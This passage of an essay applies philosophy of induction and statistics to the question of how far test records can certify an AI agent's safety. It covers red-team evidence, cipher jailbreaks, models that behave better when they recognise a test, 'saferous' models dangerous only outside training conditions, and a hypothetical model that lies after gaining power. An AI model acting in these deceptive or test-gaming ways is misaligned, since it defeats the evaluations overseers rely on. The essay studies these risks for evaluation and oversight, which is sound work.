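The calculations so far assume that the agent has a fixed but unknown failure rate and that tasks are independent. Bruno de Finetti, who held that probabilities are personal degrees of belief, showed how to replace these assumptions with a judgement about the observations themselves. A sequence is exchangeable for someone if they think the joint probability of the results doesn't depend on their order. For example, they would think one failure followed by 2,999 clean tasks is just as probable as 2,999 clean tasks followed by one failure.

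De Finetti proved that anyone who judges an infinite sequence exchangeable must assign it the same probabilities as someone who believes the trials are independent with a fixed but unknown rate and has a prior over that rate. The theorem does not determine the prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes exchangeability as a natural way to formalise Hume's assumption that the past resembles the future, since it treats past and future cases alike. On this view, Bayesians have not proved the Uniformity Principle, but they have clarified what people assume when they rely on it. Colin Howson compares Bayesian reasoning to logic because it is sound only given appropriate premises.

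Exchangeability is a reasonable judgement about the 3,000 tests and the nine million familiar tasks if each task runs in a fresh session. If one task can affect the next, even a long record may contain little information. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, warns that 2,000 dependent observations can be far less informative than 2,000 independent ones.

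The developer can tell the million new tasks apart from the old ones. It may therefore think that order doesn't matter within either group, without assuming that an old task could be swapped with a new one. Statisticians call this partial exchangeability. The agent then has two unknown failure rates, one for each kind of task, and the developer has to judge how they are related.

### Carnap and universal laws

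Rudolf Carnap hoped that logic could do what the principle of indifference had not, and fix how strongly any evidence supports any prediction. He worked from axioms about the probabilities of observations. By 1952 these had led him to a whole continuum of inductive methods. For two possible outcomes, they give:

chance of failure on the next task = (failures so far + k) ÷ (tasks so far + 2k)

The number k can take any positive value, and logic does not determine which is right. A larger k makes predictions change more slowly as evidence comes in. After 3,000 clean tests, the chance of failure is 1 in 3,002 if k is 1, as in Laplace's rule, 1 in 32 if k is 100, and about 1 in 300,000 if k is 0.01.

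All these methods also give universal laws a probability of zero. With Laplace's method, the chance of m more clean tasks after n clean ones is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which falls towards zero as m grows, however large n is. The same happens for every other positive value of k. So if there could be infinitely many ravens, no number of black ones would raise the probability that all ravens are black above zero. Carnap replied that in practice people need confidence only in the next instance of a law. That may be enough for a customer with one task for the agent, but a developer with 10 million tasks needs confidence in something much closer to the law itself.

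Claim C, that the agent will not fail in any situation, is a universal law. A Bayesian can give it a positive probability only by starting with a positive prior for it, as the second developer did with "never fails".

### Do different priors converge?

Subjective Bayesians often answer worries about priors by citing theorems on the merging of opinions, such as one David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. *Essays on Learning and Induction* states the main condition, which is that two people's priors must assign probability zero to the same events. If this holds, and both people update on the same growing body of evidence, each is certain that their posteriors will eventually converge.

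The two developers do not meet this condition. The first gives probability zero to the agent never failing in an endless series of tasks, while the second gives it one half. If the agent keeps behaving well, they will come to agree about the next 10 million tasks, but very slowly. The first developer would need about 190 million clean tests, 19 times the length of the deployment, to be 95% confident of 10 million more. A single failure, the event they are trying to predict, would end the disagreement at once, because the second developer would have to give up "never fails" and would then have the same posterior as the first.

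Nielsen and Stewart show in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that two ideally rational people can share a finite amount of evidence and still disagree, and that the evidence may even move their opinions further apart. Even an infinite amount may not prevent this unless their priors meet suitable conditions. Gordon Belot makes the opposite complaint, that the convergence theorems require a kind of arrogance, because Bayesians must be certain of succeeding at tasks at which they typically fail, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bayesian Epistemology*.

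### Why testing cannot certify very reliable software

Engineers met the same problem when aircraft began to depend on software. Regulators wanted catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion hours of flight. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note that this demand is not extravagant, because at that rate 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure.

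They considered a program that had run for a time t₀ without failing, and used a flat prior over its failure rate per hour. The probability that it survives for a further time t is then t₀/(t₀ + t), which is the rule of succession with hours in place of tasks. The program therefore has an even chance of running for another t₀, so an engineer with no other evidence would need to have watched it run for a billion hours without failing to be 50% confident of a billion more.

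A more favourable prior reduces the testing needed, but only by substituting prior belief for test evidence. Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours of testing without failure, that a program had a 50% chance of surviving a million more. In one of their examples, the person needed a prior probability of 0.458 that it would survive a million hours, so the testing added only about four percentage points.

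Butler and Finelli (1991) reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* by calculating how long a test would have to run. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, a tester running a single copy will wait about 1.14 million years on average to see one failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait is still 114 years.

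They also considered running three separately written versions of a program and taking a majority vote. If the versions fail independently, each once in a million runs, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers may make similar mistakes, and testing whether joint failures are that rare takes as long as testing the whole system. A developer who adds a second AI model to check the agent's actions faces the same problem, particularly if the two models learned from similar data.

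AI developers can, however, run many copies of an agent at once and complete tests much faster than aircraft can log flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledge that cheaper computing has made much longer tests feasible. They add that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the procedure for detecting failures is trustworthy. A developer that ran 190 million tests would need to check them all with a method that almost never missed a harmful act. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the idea, which others had attributed to them, that there is one numerical limit to what anyone can establish about software. The limit depends on the system and on what other evidence is available.

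### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor may have good evidence for a few beliefs about a system but not enough to justify a complete prior. Peter Bishop and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference for this situation. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains that the method aims to avoid putting beliefs into the prior that the assessor does not hold, and to find the most pessimistic claim that the evidence allows.

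Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, set out a general version. The assessor states only the probability that the failure rate lies in each of a few ranges. Many priors fit these probabilities, and the method finds the one that gives future success the lowest probability. In one example, an assessor with a uniform prior needs 4,602 clean tests to be 99% confident that the next 46 runs will be clean. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges, the required number of tests rises to 46,861.

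Suppose the second developer has good grounds for giving "never fails" a probability of one half, but none for spreading the other half uniformly over the possible failure rates. In the worst case, that other half all falls on a rate of about one failure in 1.1 million tasks, which is low enough to pass 3,000 tests easily and high enough to make a failure in 10 million tasks almost certain. The chance of 10 million clean tasks is then about 0.50 instead of 0.9997. This is almost exactly the probability the developer gave to "never fails" before any testing, and the rest of the earlier figure depended on the uniform spread. If the developer had run 10 million clean tests, the worst-case figure would be about 0.83. After a single failure it would be zero, because the failure would rule out "never fails" and the developer has no grounds for ruling out any other failure rate.

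Researchers have begun to apply these methods to learned systems. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study software that decides whether to interrupt a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre. The software can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. They show that if operational records do not distinguish these failures, even an assessor who tries to use the records cautiously may reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

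They also describe work by Bishop and colleagues on staged deployment, in which a manufacturer begins with limited use and expands it as safe operation improves the conservative forecast. The developer could release its agent in the same way. With the uniform prior, it can be 95% confident that the agent will complete about the next 150 tasks without a failure, and each stage without a failure justifies a slightly larger one. Staging lets the developer stop soon after the first failure, but it does not improve the odds of getting through all 10 million tasks without one.

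*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* uses a set of priors instead of a single one and reports the resulting range of posteriors. A wide range means the reliability estimate depends heavily on the choice of prior.

### From old tasks to new ones

None of these calculations applies yet to claim B, that the failure rate is low on tasks from a different distribution. To assess that claim, the developer needs a joint prior over the failure rates on both kinds of task.

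Suppose that on each kind of task the agent is either safe, failing once in a million tasks, or unsafe, failing once in a hundred. Before testing, the developer considers the two equally likely for each kind. The 3,000 clean tests make it practically certain that the agent is safe on old tasks, because an unsafe agent would have had less than one chance in a trillion of passing them all.

What this implies about the new tasks depends on how the developer thought safety on old tasks and safety on new ones were connected. If it thought they were independent, the probability that the agent is safe on new tasks is still 0.5. If it was 90% sure that the agent would be either safe on both or unsafe on both, the probability rises to 0.9. But the developer assumed that figure, and three billion clean tests on old tasks would not raise it, because they could only confirm that the agent is safe on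 old tasks. At 0.9, the expected number of harmful acts in the million new tasks is still about 1,000, nearly all because of the one in ten chance that the agent is unsafe on them.

A small number of tests on the new tasks would help much more. If the agent passes 300 such tests, the probability that it is safe on those tasks rises from 0.9 to about 0.995. Even for a developer who had assumed independence, the probability would rise from 0.5 to about 0.95.

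The *Hierarchical Imprecise Probability* model makes the same kind of assumption explicitly. It treats broad domains such as law and coding as independent, so success in one does not raise confidence in the other. Within a domain, it treats subdomains as related, so results on Python tasks affect the estimate for C++ tasks. The assessor decides where to draw these boundaries.

If the developer cannot test its agent on the new tasks, it needs other support for the 0.9, such as the record of earlier agents that moved from familiar tasks to unfamiliar ones. If 20 out of 20 stayed safe, the rule of succession gives the next agent a 21/22 chance of staying safe, or about 0.95. Littlewood and Strigini considered this kind of argument in 1993 for programs produced by a method that had always succeeded before. They pointed out that a few successes leave a substantial chance of failure, and that the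 new program may differ from the earlier ones in some way that matters. They knew of no convincing measure of how similar two programs are, and the developer would need one for both its agents and its tasks.

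## Popper's falsificationism, from 1934

Bayesians disagree about how far a clean test record should raise a developer's confidence, while Karl Popper held that it should not raise it at all. In *Logik der Forschung* (1934), published in English in 1959 as *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he accepted Hume's argument and denied that science needs induction. *An exchange with Bruce Nielson*, a blog debate about Popper and machine learning, quotes Popper's recollection that when he told a meeting of philosophers in London in 1936 that he did not believe in induction, they took it for a joke and clapped.

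### Conjecture, refutation and corroboration

Popper began from a logical asymmetry. One white raven disproves the claim that all ravens are black, but no number of black ravens can prove it. If a hypothesis entails a prediction and the prediction turns out false, it follows deductively that the hypothesis is false. Popper concluded that scientists can learn from experience without arguing from observed cases to unobserved ones.

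Scientists need hypotheses to test, and Popper thought they had to guess them. David Miller, a philosopher who worked with Popper and still defends him, explains why in *Machine Guessing* (2011). Any set of experiences can be generalised in countless ways, so scientists cannot work out from experience alone which generalisation to adopt. They can only use it to rule out some of the generalisations that people have already thought of.

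Popper advised scientists to prefer bold conjectures, which rule out more and are therefore easier to refute. Claim C, that the agent will not fail in any situation, is very bold in this sense. A Popperian would think it well worth trying to refute, but would not for that reason think it likely to be true.

Popper called a hypothesis corroborated when it had survived serious attempts to refute it. Passing a severe test, one that a false hypothesis would very probably fail, corroborates a hypothesis more than passing an easy one. But corroboration is only a report on past performance, and Popper wrote that "it could not be used to predict future performance".

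### The Duhem problem

A hypothesis rarely entails a prediction by itself. An astronomer who tests a theory by looking through a telescope also assumes that the telescope works and that the optical theory behind it is correct. If the prediction fails, the astronomer can deduce only that the theory being tested or at least one of these assumptions is false. This difficulty is named after the French physicist Pierre Duhem.

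Suppose the developer runs one more test, and the grading program reports that the agent deleted a customer's database. This contradicts "the agent never does harm" only if the grader works and the task did not call for the deletion. An engineer reading the log might find that the agent had removed a temporary copy, or that the prompt included an instruction to clear out all the old records. The developer could use either discovery to defend the hypothesis, but could also defend it with an invented excuse.

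The same holds for measured failure rates. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a measured rate depends on the scoring rule, the sampling and the method of provoking harm as well as on the model. Changing any of these can produce a different rate for the same model.

Popper knew about the problem and answered it with rules of method. According to *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction* (Frederick, 2020), these rules let scientists revise a background assumption to save a theory only if the revision also solves some other problem. Ideally, the revision should also yield new predictions that survive testing. By this standard, a developer may explain a failed task by saying that the grader mistakes temporary copies for originals, because this predicts similar mistakes in other logs, where an engineer can look for them. Saying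 that the task was unrepresentative predicts nothing, and a developer could use that explanation to drop every failed task and never record a failure.

Popper also required a reproducible effect before counting a theory as refuted. An agent's output can vary from run to run, so a developer may have to repeat the task many times. If the agent deletes the database in about one run in 50, other people can check that frequency, even though the deletion won't happen in most of their runs.

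Imre Lakatos, a colleague of Popper's at the London School of Economics, went further. Buchholz and Raidl (2022), in *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks*, summarise his view that scientists reject a theory by agreement and do not strictly disprove it, because their observations depend on other theories they have agreed not to question. He also held that a theory is not falsified until a better one replaces it. For the developer, a better theory might be that the agent deletes files whenever the disk is nearly full. This explains the failure and suggests where to look for others, so it is more useful than knowing only that the agent is not perfectly safe.

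Passes depend on background assumptions too, because a grader that misses harmful acts will record failures as passes. A developer could check for this fault by testing the grader on logs that contain known harmful acts.

### The objection from rational prediction

The American philosopher Wesley Salmon argued from 1965 onwards that science as Popper described it could not guide action. In *Rational Prediction* (Salmon, 1981), he distinguishes predictions that people make to test a theory from those they make to decide what to do. A false prediction can teach a scientist a great deal, but it may be disastrous for someone who has acted on it.

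The evidence so far is consistent with many generalisations that make conflicting predictions. After 3,000 clean tests, the developer has refuted neither "the agent never does harm" nor "the agent does harm on every task of the new kind". To act rationally, the developer needs a reason to base its predictions on one of them. Popper's answer was to prefer the better corroborated theory. Salmon replied that if corroboration is no guide to the future, it gives no reason to prefer one theory's predictions to another's, and if it is a guide, Popper is relying on induction after all.

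Lakatos made a similar complaint in 1974. He wanted Popper to add a modest inductive principle linking a theory's corroboration to its closeness to the truth. Without one, he thought, the rules of scientific method were like the rules of a game.

Popper's colleague John Watkins replied to Salmon that someone who has to choose between two equally useful hypotheses should choose the better corroborated one, because there is nothing else to go on. Salmon pointed out that the person could also toss a coin, or pick the hypothesis with fewer letters. If Watkins meant that there was nothing else *rational* to go on, he was assuming what he had to show.

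Popper endorsed Watkins's answer and gave one of his own. He said that we should not rely on any theory, but should prefer the best-tested one as a basis for action, because nothing is more rational than a well-conducted critical discussion. Salmon thought a sceptic could defend making predictions from fortune cookies in the same way, because if no method of prediction has any rational support, no method is more rational than another.

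Popper also insisted that theories make predictions but statements about their corroboration do not. Salmon accepted this, but compared the advice to act on the best-corroborated theory to a "No smoking" notice, which predicts nothing yet affects whether people smoke. Popper's advice likewise determines which predictions people act on, so it needs a defence.

### Popper's successors on acting without induction

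Frederick accepts Popper's account of science but thinks it contradicts Popper's advice to act on the best-tested theory. Scientists who try to refute a theory act against it without being irrational. Galileo, for example, built a telescope although the best optical theory of the time, Kepler's, ruled one out. Frederick concludes that we can rationally act either on the best-tested theory or against it.

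Miller rejects the demand for support. In *Overcoming the Justificationist Addiction* (Miller, 2007), he argues that we can rationally adopt a proposal or decline to, but we cannot rationally keep one that has failed serious criticism. Continued failure to find fault with a proposal does nothing to secure it. On this view, the 3,000 tests gave the developer 3,000 chances to find an objection to releasing the agent, and finding none does not support releasing it.

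Alan Musgrave takes a milder line in *How Popper [Might Have] Solved the Problem of Induction* (2004). He argues that Hume's sceptical conclusion needs two premises, that induction is invalid and that it is reasonable to believe only what one can justify. Popper could accept the first and reject the second. Musgrave separates reasons for a belief, which are evidence that it is true, from reasons for believing it. Failed attempts to show that a view is false do not prove it true, but they do give people a reason to believe it for the time being.

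Musgrave admits that the case for adopting this approach is circular, but replies that every general theory of reasonable belief has the same problem. Miller sees this as a relapse into seeking justification. Schramm, in *Methodological Objectivism and Critical Rationalist 'Induction'*, thinks that Miller's version of Popper doesn't solve the problem of induction and that Musgrave's amounts to a kind of inductivism. Norton (2024), in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, considers Popper's project bold and rigorous but bound to fail, because science cannot do without induction.

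If two agents were alike in price and ability, but one had passed 3,000 tests and the other was untested, nearly every developer would release the first. Frederick's position permits releasing either. A follower of Miller might criticise the plan to release the untested agent by citing the well-tested theory that untested software often goes wrong. But that theory was tested only on earlier software, so applying it to this agent raises Salmon's question again. Musgrave supplies a reason to prefer the tested agent, but only for someone who accepts that surviving criticism makes a belief reasonable, and that principle functions as an inductive one. The replies therefore seem to give the developer no reason for its preference that is independent of induction.

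Even the decision to reject an agent that has failed a test depends on induction. A genuine harmful act proves that "this agent never does harm" is false, but it does not prove that the agent will do harm again. A developer who withholds the agent because of that act expects it to go on behaving as it did in the test.

### Severe tests

Someone can adopt Popper's demand for severe tests without his ban on induction, as the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo has done. On Mayo's account, data are good evidence for a claim only if they fit the claim and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit had the claim been false. She uses probabilities from statistical theory to calculate how severe a test is, and treats passing a severe test as a positive reason to accept the claim.

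If an agent fails on a proportion p of tasks, the probability that n independent tasks will include at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For 3,000 tasks, this gives 0.95 if the true rate is 1 in 1,000, 0.26 if it is 1 in 10,000, and 0.03 if it is 1 in 100,000. The clean record is therefore severe evidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. It is almost no evidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, because an agent with exactly that rate would pass all the tests 97 times out of 100. Such an agent would do about 90 harmful acts in the nine million familiar tasks. The developer would need about 300,000 tasks to test for that rate as severely as the 3,000 tasks test for a rate of 1 in 1,000.

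These figures assume that the tasks are independent, as they are in the worked case. Many public test sets contain groups of prompts written from the same template, and a model tends to respond to them similarly. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey sampling, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a group and ρ is the correlation within it. If the 3,000 tasks came from 120 templates with 25 variants each, and ρ were 0.1, they would count as only about 880 independent tasks. The chance of catching an agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks would then be roughly 0.59 instead of 0.95.

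The calculation needs no prior, which many statisticians count as an advantage. Bayesians object that leaving out the prior can make the result misleading. Suppose 99% of a workshop's agents fail once in 1,000 tasks and the other 1% fail once in a million. An agent from this workshop that passes 3,000 tests has passed a severe test by Mayo's standard, but it still has about an 83% chance of being one that fails once in 1,000 tasks. A severity of 0.95 describes the test and does not mean that the claim has a 95% chance of being true.

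The 3,000 results on familiar tasks don't test claim B, that the failure rate is low on tasks from a different distribution, because they would have been just as clean if B were false. Running 300 tasks of the new kind would test it, because if the failure rate on such tasks were 1 in 100, the chance of seeing at least one failure would be 0.95.

A red team, a group that deliberately tries to make a model misbehave, tests claim C more severely than random draws do. But its results are a poor guide to claim A, because the team picks cases for their difficulty rather than for how typical they are.

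### Network training as falsification

Popper thought that machines could learn from experience in favourable conditions. In a passage from *Realism and the Aim of Science*, reproduced in *An exchange with Bruce Nielson*, he describes a machine that monitors steel and brass balls as they roll out of a pipe at one a second. With suitable detectors and counters, it might discover that the steel balls always come in threes. Popper argued that it would succeed because its makers had arranged the balls so that a simple counting rule worked. He also argued that nobody could find out by induction whether conditions suited the rule. When new tasks arrive, an AI agent's developer likewise cannot find out by induction whether they suit the agent.

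Buchholz and Raidl argued in 2022 that training a neural network is a form of falsification. They treat each setting of the network's weights as a hypothesis, which the training algorithm rejects in favour of another that makes smaller errors. The algorithm averages errors over many examples, so one mislabelled example does not decide the outcome. They compare this to Popper's demand that a refuting effect be reproducible. They liken the network's design, which stays fixed during training, to the instruments that scientists agree not to question. They also compare the algorithm's tendency to settle on simple solutions with Popper's preference for simple hypotheses.

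They acknowledge large differences. Scientists look for new evidence that might refute a theory, whereas the networks they discuss learn passively from a fixed set of data. Training also aims at a low average error, while a single exception can refute a universal law. The comparison also slightly overstates what the algorithm does, because in practice it usually estimates each adjustment from a small batch of examples and does not check that the new weights do better on the whole training set.

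The paper is now mainly of historical interest as a description of how developers train models. Developers often train models further on failures that red teams have found, which is close to the active search for problematic data that Buchholz and Raidl recommended. But an agent's success on those cases is not a severe test of its safety elsewhere, because the developer adjusted the weights until the agent handled them and would have done so whether or not it was safe on anything else.

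### Clean results and single failures

Popperians often say that we learn only from failures, or, as Miller puts it, that "confirmation teaches us nothing". Kaur tests a version of this idea by using likelihood ratios to calculate how much each possible result of a red-team evaluation should change an evaluator's mind. Kaur defines an evaluation's evidential ceiling as the most that any single result can shift the odds, given a fixed testing budget. A test made of fixed prompts reaches its ceiling for evidence of safety when it finds no harm, and rescoring the same results cannot raise that ceiling.

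Kaur's main example uses 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. It compares the hypothesis that the model gives a harmful output to 1% of such prompts with the hypothesis that it does so for 0.5%. The probabilities below come from the binomial formula. Evidence is measured in bits, each of which doubles the odds.

| Result from 520 prompts | Probability if the rate is 1% | Probability if the rate is 0.5% | Factor in favour of 0.5% | Bits |
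|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful output | 0.0054 | 0.074 | 13.7 | 3.78 |
| One harmful output | 0.028 | 0.193 | 6.8 | 2.77 |

The arithmetic is right, and the clean result does carry about 1.4 times as many bits as the single failure. But both results favour the safer hypothesis. A model with a 1% rate should produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, and one with a 0.5% rate between two and three, so a single harmful output favours the lower rate. Only four or more would favour the higher one. The example therefore does not show a clean record outweighing evidence of danger.

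That does happen in a narrow range of rates. Suppose there are 520 prompts and one hypothesis gives twice the failure rate of the other. When the higher rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure, and the failure still counts against the model. The two results are equally informative at the bottom of that range, and above the top a single failure counts in the model's favour. If the rates are 0.2% and 0.1%, for example, a clean result multiplies the odds on the lower rate by about 1.7, while one failure multiplies the odds on the higher rate by about 1.2.

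At lower failure rates, failures are much more informative than clean tests. If the developer wants to know whether its agent fails once in 100,000 tasks or once in 200,000, its 3,000 clean tests raise the odds on the lower rate by a factor of only about 1.015, whereas a single failure would have nearly doubled the odds on the higher one. The Popperian slogan is therefore close to the truth for rates this low, which matter in a deployment of 10 million tasks.

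This is also true of universal claims. Kaur treats separately the question of whether any method can provoke a model into some harmful output. A failure that testers can reproduce nearly settles this question, subject to the chance of a false alarm, while a clean result is little evidence either way when the behaviour is rare. Kaur's abstract contrasts the clean result with a "single reproduced failure", but the calculation with 520 prompts concerns one harmful output among many, which is a different question.

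However, the slogan is wrong for ordinary claims about rates. Passing all 520 prompts does not contradict a 1% failure rate, since a model with that rate would pass them all about once in 190 attempts. A Popperian therefore cannot defend the slogan by replying that we learn from a clean result only because it refutes a rival. Buchholz and Raidl note that Popper's idea of falsification does not extend directly to probabilistic hypotheses, because they are not universal statements. The logical asymmetry between black and white ravens disappears for any rate strictly between 0 and 1, because every finite record is possible under every such rate. Both passes and failures can only make some rates less credible than others.

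How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts with even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator should then want a clean result that shifts the odds by a factor of 100. Distinguishing a 1% rate from half that rate takes 915 prompts. The same comparison takes 9,204 prompts for a 0.1% rate and 92,097 for a 0.01% rate. The developer's 3,000 tests are enough only for the 1% rate.

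A more discriminating test can achieve the same with far fewer trials. For example, a red-team campaign might succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a particular model, the odds that the model is safe rise by a factor of nine, which is as much as about 4,400 fixed prompts would raise them at a harm rate of 0.1%. A high success rate is not enough to make an attack a good test, because if the campaign also succeeded against 90% of safe models, its failure would be no evidence of safety. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because the attackers adapt each prompt to the model's earlier answers.

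To use this method, evaluators need to know how often the campaign succeeds against unsafe models. Kaur suggests measuring this rate on a model known to have the dangerous capability. Few laboratories publish such a rate, and it would overstate the campaign's success against any model that behaves better when it recognises a test.

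## Goodman's riddle and the claim that alignment cannot be tested, from 1955

Hume, the Bayesians and Popper all leave open which words to use to describe the evidence. The developer in the worked case calls its 3,000 test runs "harmless" and wants to know whether future runs will be harmless too. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that the same observations can support opposite predictions, depending on how we describe them. He called this the new riddle of induction.

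### Grue

Goodman's example uses an invented word, "grue". Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, defines it using some future time t, such as the start of 2030. An object is grue if people observe it before t and it is green, or if they do not observe it before t and it is blue.

Under the exact definition, an emerald does not have to change colour to be grue. One dug up in 2020 is grue because it is green and was observed before t, and it can stay green for ever. Some writers suggest otherwise by defining grue things more loosely, as green until t and blue afterwards.

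Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But an emerald that a miner first uncovers in 2031 will be green if the first hypothesis is true and blue if the second is.

The Uniformity Principle, that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, does not help us choose between predicting green emeralds and predicting blue ones. Someone who expects emeralds found after 2030 to be blue also expects them to resemble earlier emeralds, because all of them would be grue. Whatever happens next will resemble the past in some respect, so the principle rules out nothing until we say which respects count.

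Emeralds observed before t also give no reason to prefer one hypothesis over the other. A Bayesian would assign each observation a likelihood ratio of 1, and a Popperian would say that both hypotheses have survived the same tests.

Goodman called "green" projectible, meaning that its observed instances support applying it to new cases, and held that "grue" is not. The term names the difference without explaining it. Scorzato points out that Goodman's question differed from Hume's. Goodman accepted that nobody can justify the belief that predictions will succeed, and asked what rule we use to treat some generalisations as legitimate and others as absurd. A developer who assumes that induction works still needs an answer to Goodman's question.

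### Reasons for preferring "green"

Which colour words seem to depend on a date is determined by the words we start with. Goodman made this point in reply to the objection that the definition of "grue" mentions a date. He invented "bleen", which is like "grue" with the colours swapped. Someone who grew up with these two words would need a date to define "green", as "grue if observed before t, and bleen otherwise".

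Goodman's own answer was entrenchment. People have used "green" in countless predictions and "grue" in hardly any, and he concluded that this history is the only reason to favour "green". Past success cannot be the reason, since predictions of grue emeralds would have been right just as often. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, finds this conclusion somewhat pessimistic, because the history of a word may be an accident. A community that had always used "grue" would have equally good grounds for expecting blue emeralds. Entrenchment also gives little guidance on new subjects. People have long described tools and employees as safe, but they have little experience of using the word to predict what AI agents will do.

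W. V. Quine argued in 1969 that our words are entrenched because evolution shaped human senses to notice similarities that helped our ancestors survive and to ignore others. Green things look alike to us, and grue things do not, because recognising green things was useful.

Natural selection may explain why we prefer "green" to "grue", but a defender of "grue" can accept that explanation. Before t, ancestors who tracked grue things would have picked the same leaves as ancestors who tracked green ones, so natural selection could not have favoured either group. Quine offered only a practical justification, and he expected mature sciences to gradually replace our inborn sense of similarity with the concepts of their most successful theories. Buckner adds that evolution probably did not equip us to predict things our ancestors had no access to, such as quantum physics and protein folding, and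 AI agents are surely another example.

### Simplicity and language

Whether "all emeralds are green" is a simpler hypothesis than "all emeralds are grue" depends on the language. Many scientists would call the first simpler, and in English it is. In a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", the first becomes "all emeralds are grue if observed before 2030 and bleen otherwise", so the second is simpler.

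Scorzato generalises the point by noting that a scientist can define a symbol, Ξ, that combines all the assumptions of a theory, however contrived, and then write the theory as Ξ = 0. Every theory that fits the data can therefore look equally simple. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) make a similar point about priors in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. For any prior, there is a code that gives the shortest descriptions to the possibilities the prior makes most probable. We can therefore describe any preference as a preference for simplicity, unless we have a reason to use one language rather than another.

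Scorzato looks for that reason in measurement. A scientist who reads a thermometer gets a value with a margin of error on either side, and Scorzato argues that we cannot in general expect to measure Ξ this way. He would therefore compare the simplicity of theories only in languages whose basic quantities people can plausibly measure directly. He means this to describe how scientists choose between theories, not to show that their choices will succeed, which was Hume's question. Scorzato acknowledges that no solution has won wide acceptance in 70 years. His would be hard to apply to the agent because harmlessness is a judgement about the consequences of an act, not a quantity that people measure with an instrument.

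Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that grue is a "small-n effect", which matters less as learning problems become more complicated. Complexity theorists study how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size. Someone who knows only "grue" and "bleen" can define "green" once and then use it freely, so changing the vocabulary adds a fixed amount to the length of a description, or at worst multiplies it by something like ten. It has almost no effect on how fast descriptions grow as problems get larger. Only a difference in what the languages can express could have a large effect on that growth. For example, Newton's mechanics might look as unwieldy as Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles to someone who had never learned about differential equations.

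He does not claim to have solved the riddle, and he accepts that vocabulary could still affect a prediction about emeralds. Even a small fixed difference in description length can decide between two hypotheses that fit the data equally well. Suppose we halve a hypothesis's prior for every extra bit in its description. If the grue hypothesis takes 20 more bits than the green one, it starts out about a million times less probable, and no emerald observed before 2030 will change that ratio. In a language where the green hypothesis takes 20 more bits, the grue hypothesis has the same advantage.

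Aaronson's argument suggests that vocabulary should matter less for an AI agent, because an agent is a complicated learning problem. But a full description of what the agent does might take billions of bits. Adding "except when the new tool is present" would take very few more, and that exception could make a great difference to users.

### Safe and saferous

Ebtekar and colleagues apply the riddle to AI safety with an exception of this kind. They define "saferous" as safe while a condition E holds and dangerous otherwise, where E is any condition that holds throughout training but not when people use the model. A developer who trains a model on safe responses has therefore also trained it on saferous ones, and the training data fit both descriptions equally well.

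In the worked case, E could be the absence of the new tool. The tool was absent in all 3,000 tests and will be absent in the nine million familiar tasks, so a safe agent and a saferous one would behave identically in all of them and differ only in the million new tasks. The riddle therefore directly challenges claim B, which concerns tasks from a different distribution, but not claim A, that the failure rate is low on fresh tasks from the same pool.

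Nobody expects emeralds to be grue, partly because we know of no way the date of a stone's discovery could affect its colour. Saferous behaviour is more plausible because an agent may receive the date, a list of tools and the wording of the request as input, and any of these can affect what it does. Ebtekar and colleagues note that most jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, can be seen as introducing a condition of this kind. For example, a model might refuse a request in plain English but comply when the same request is written in a cipher that its safety training did not cover.

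In a more innocent example, some image classifiers distinguish water birds from land birds by the water in the background, so they misclassify a duck photographed on a lawn.

A developer can test for any particular E by running the agent without it, for example on 300 tasks with the new tool. But there will always be some other condition that held in all 3,300 tests.

### Arvan's argument

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, concludes from this kind of reasoning that nobody can reliably align a language model, that is, make it behave according to human values. He made the argument in a paper in *AI & Society* and in a popular article, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, published in Scientific American in January 2025.

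Arvan considers the functions a model might have learned, where a function is a rule that determines what the model does in each situation. Under one function, the model tells humans the truth. Under another, it tells them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then lies. All data from before that date fit both functions. The date has now passed without any AI system gaining power over humanity, which rules out the second function, but the same argument works with a later date. For every aligned function there are infinitely many such misaligned ones. Arvan thinks that studying a model's inner workings cannot show which kind it has learned either, because any such study covers only a tiny fraction of the situations the model could be in.

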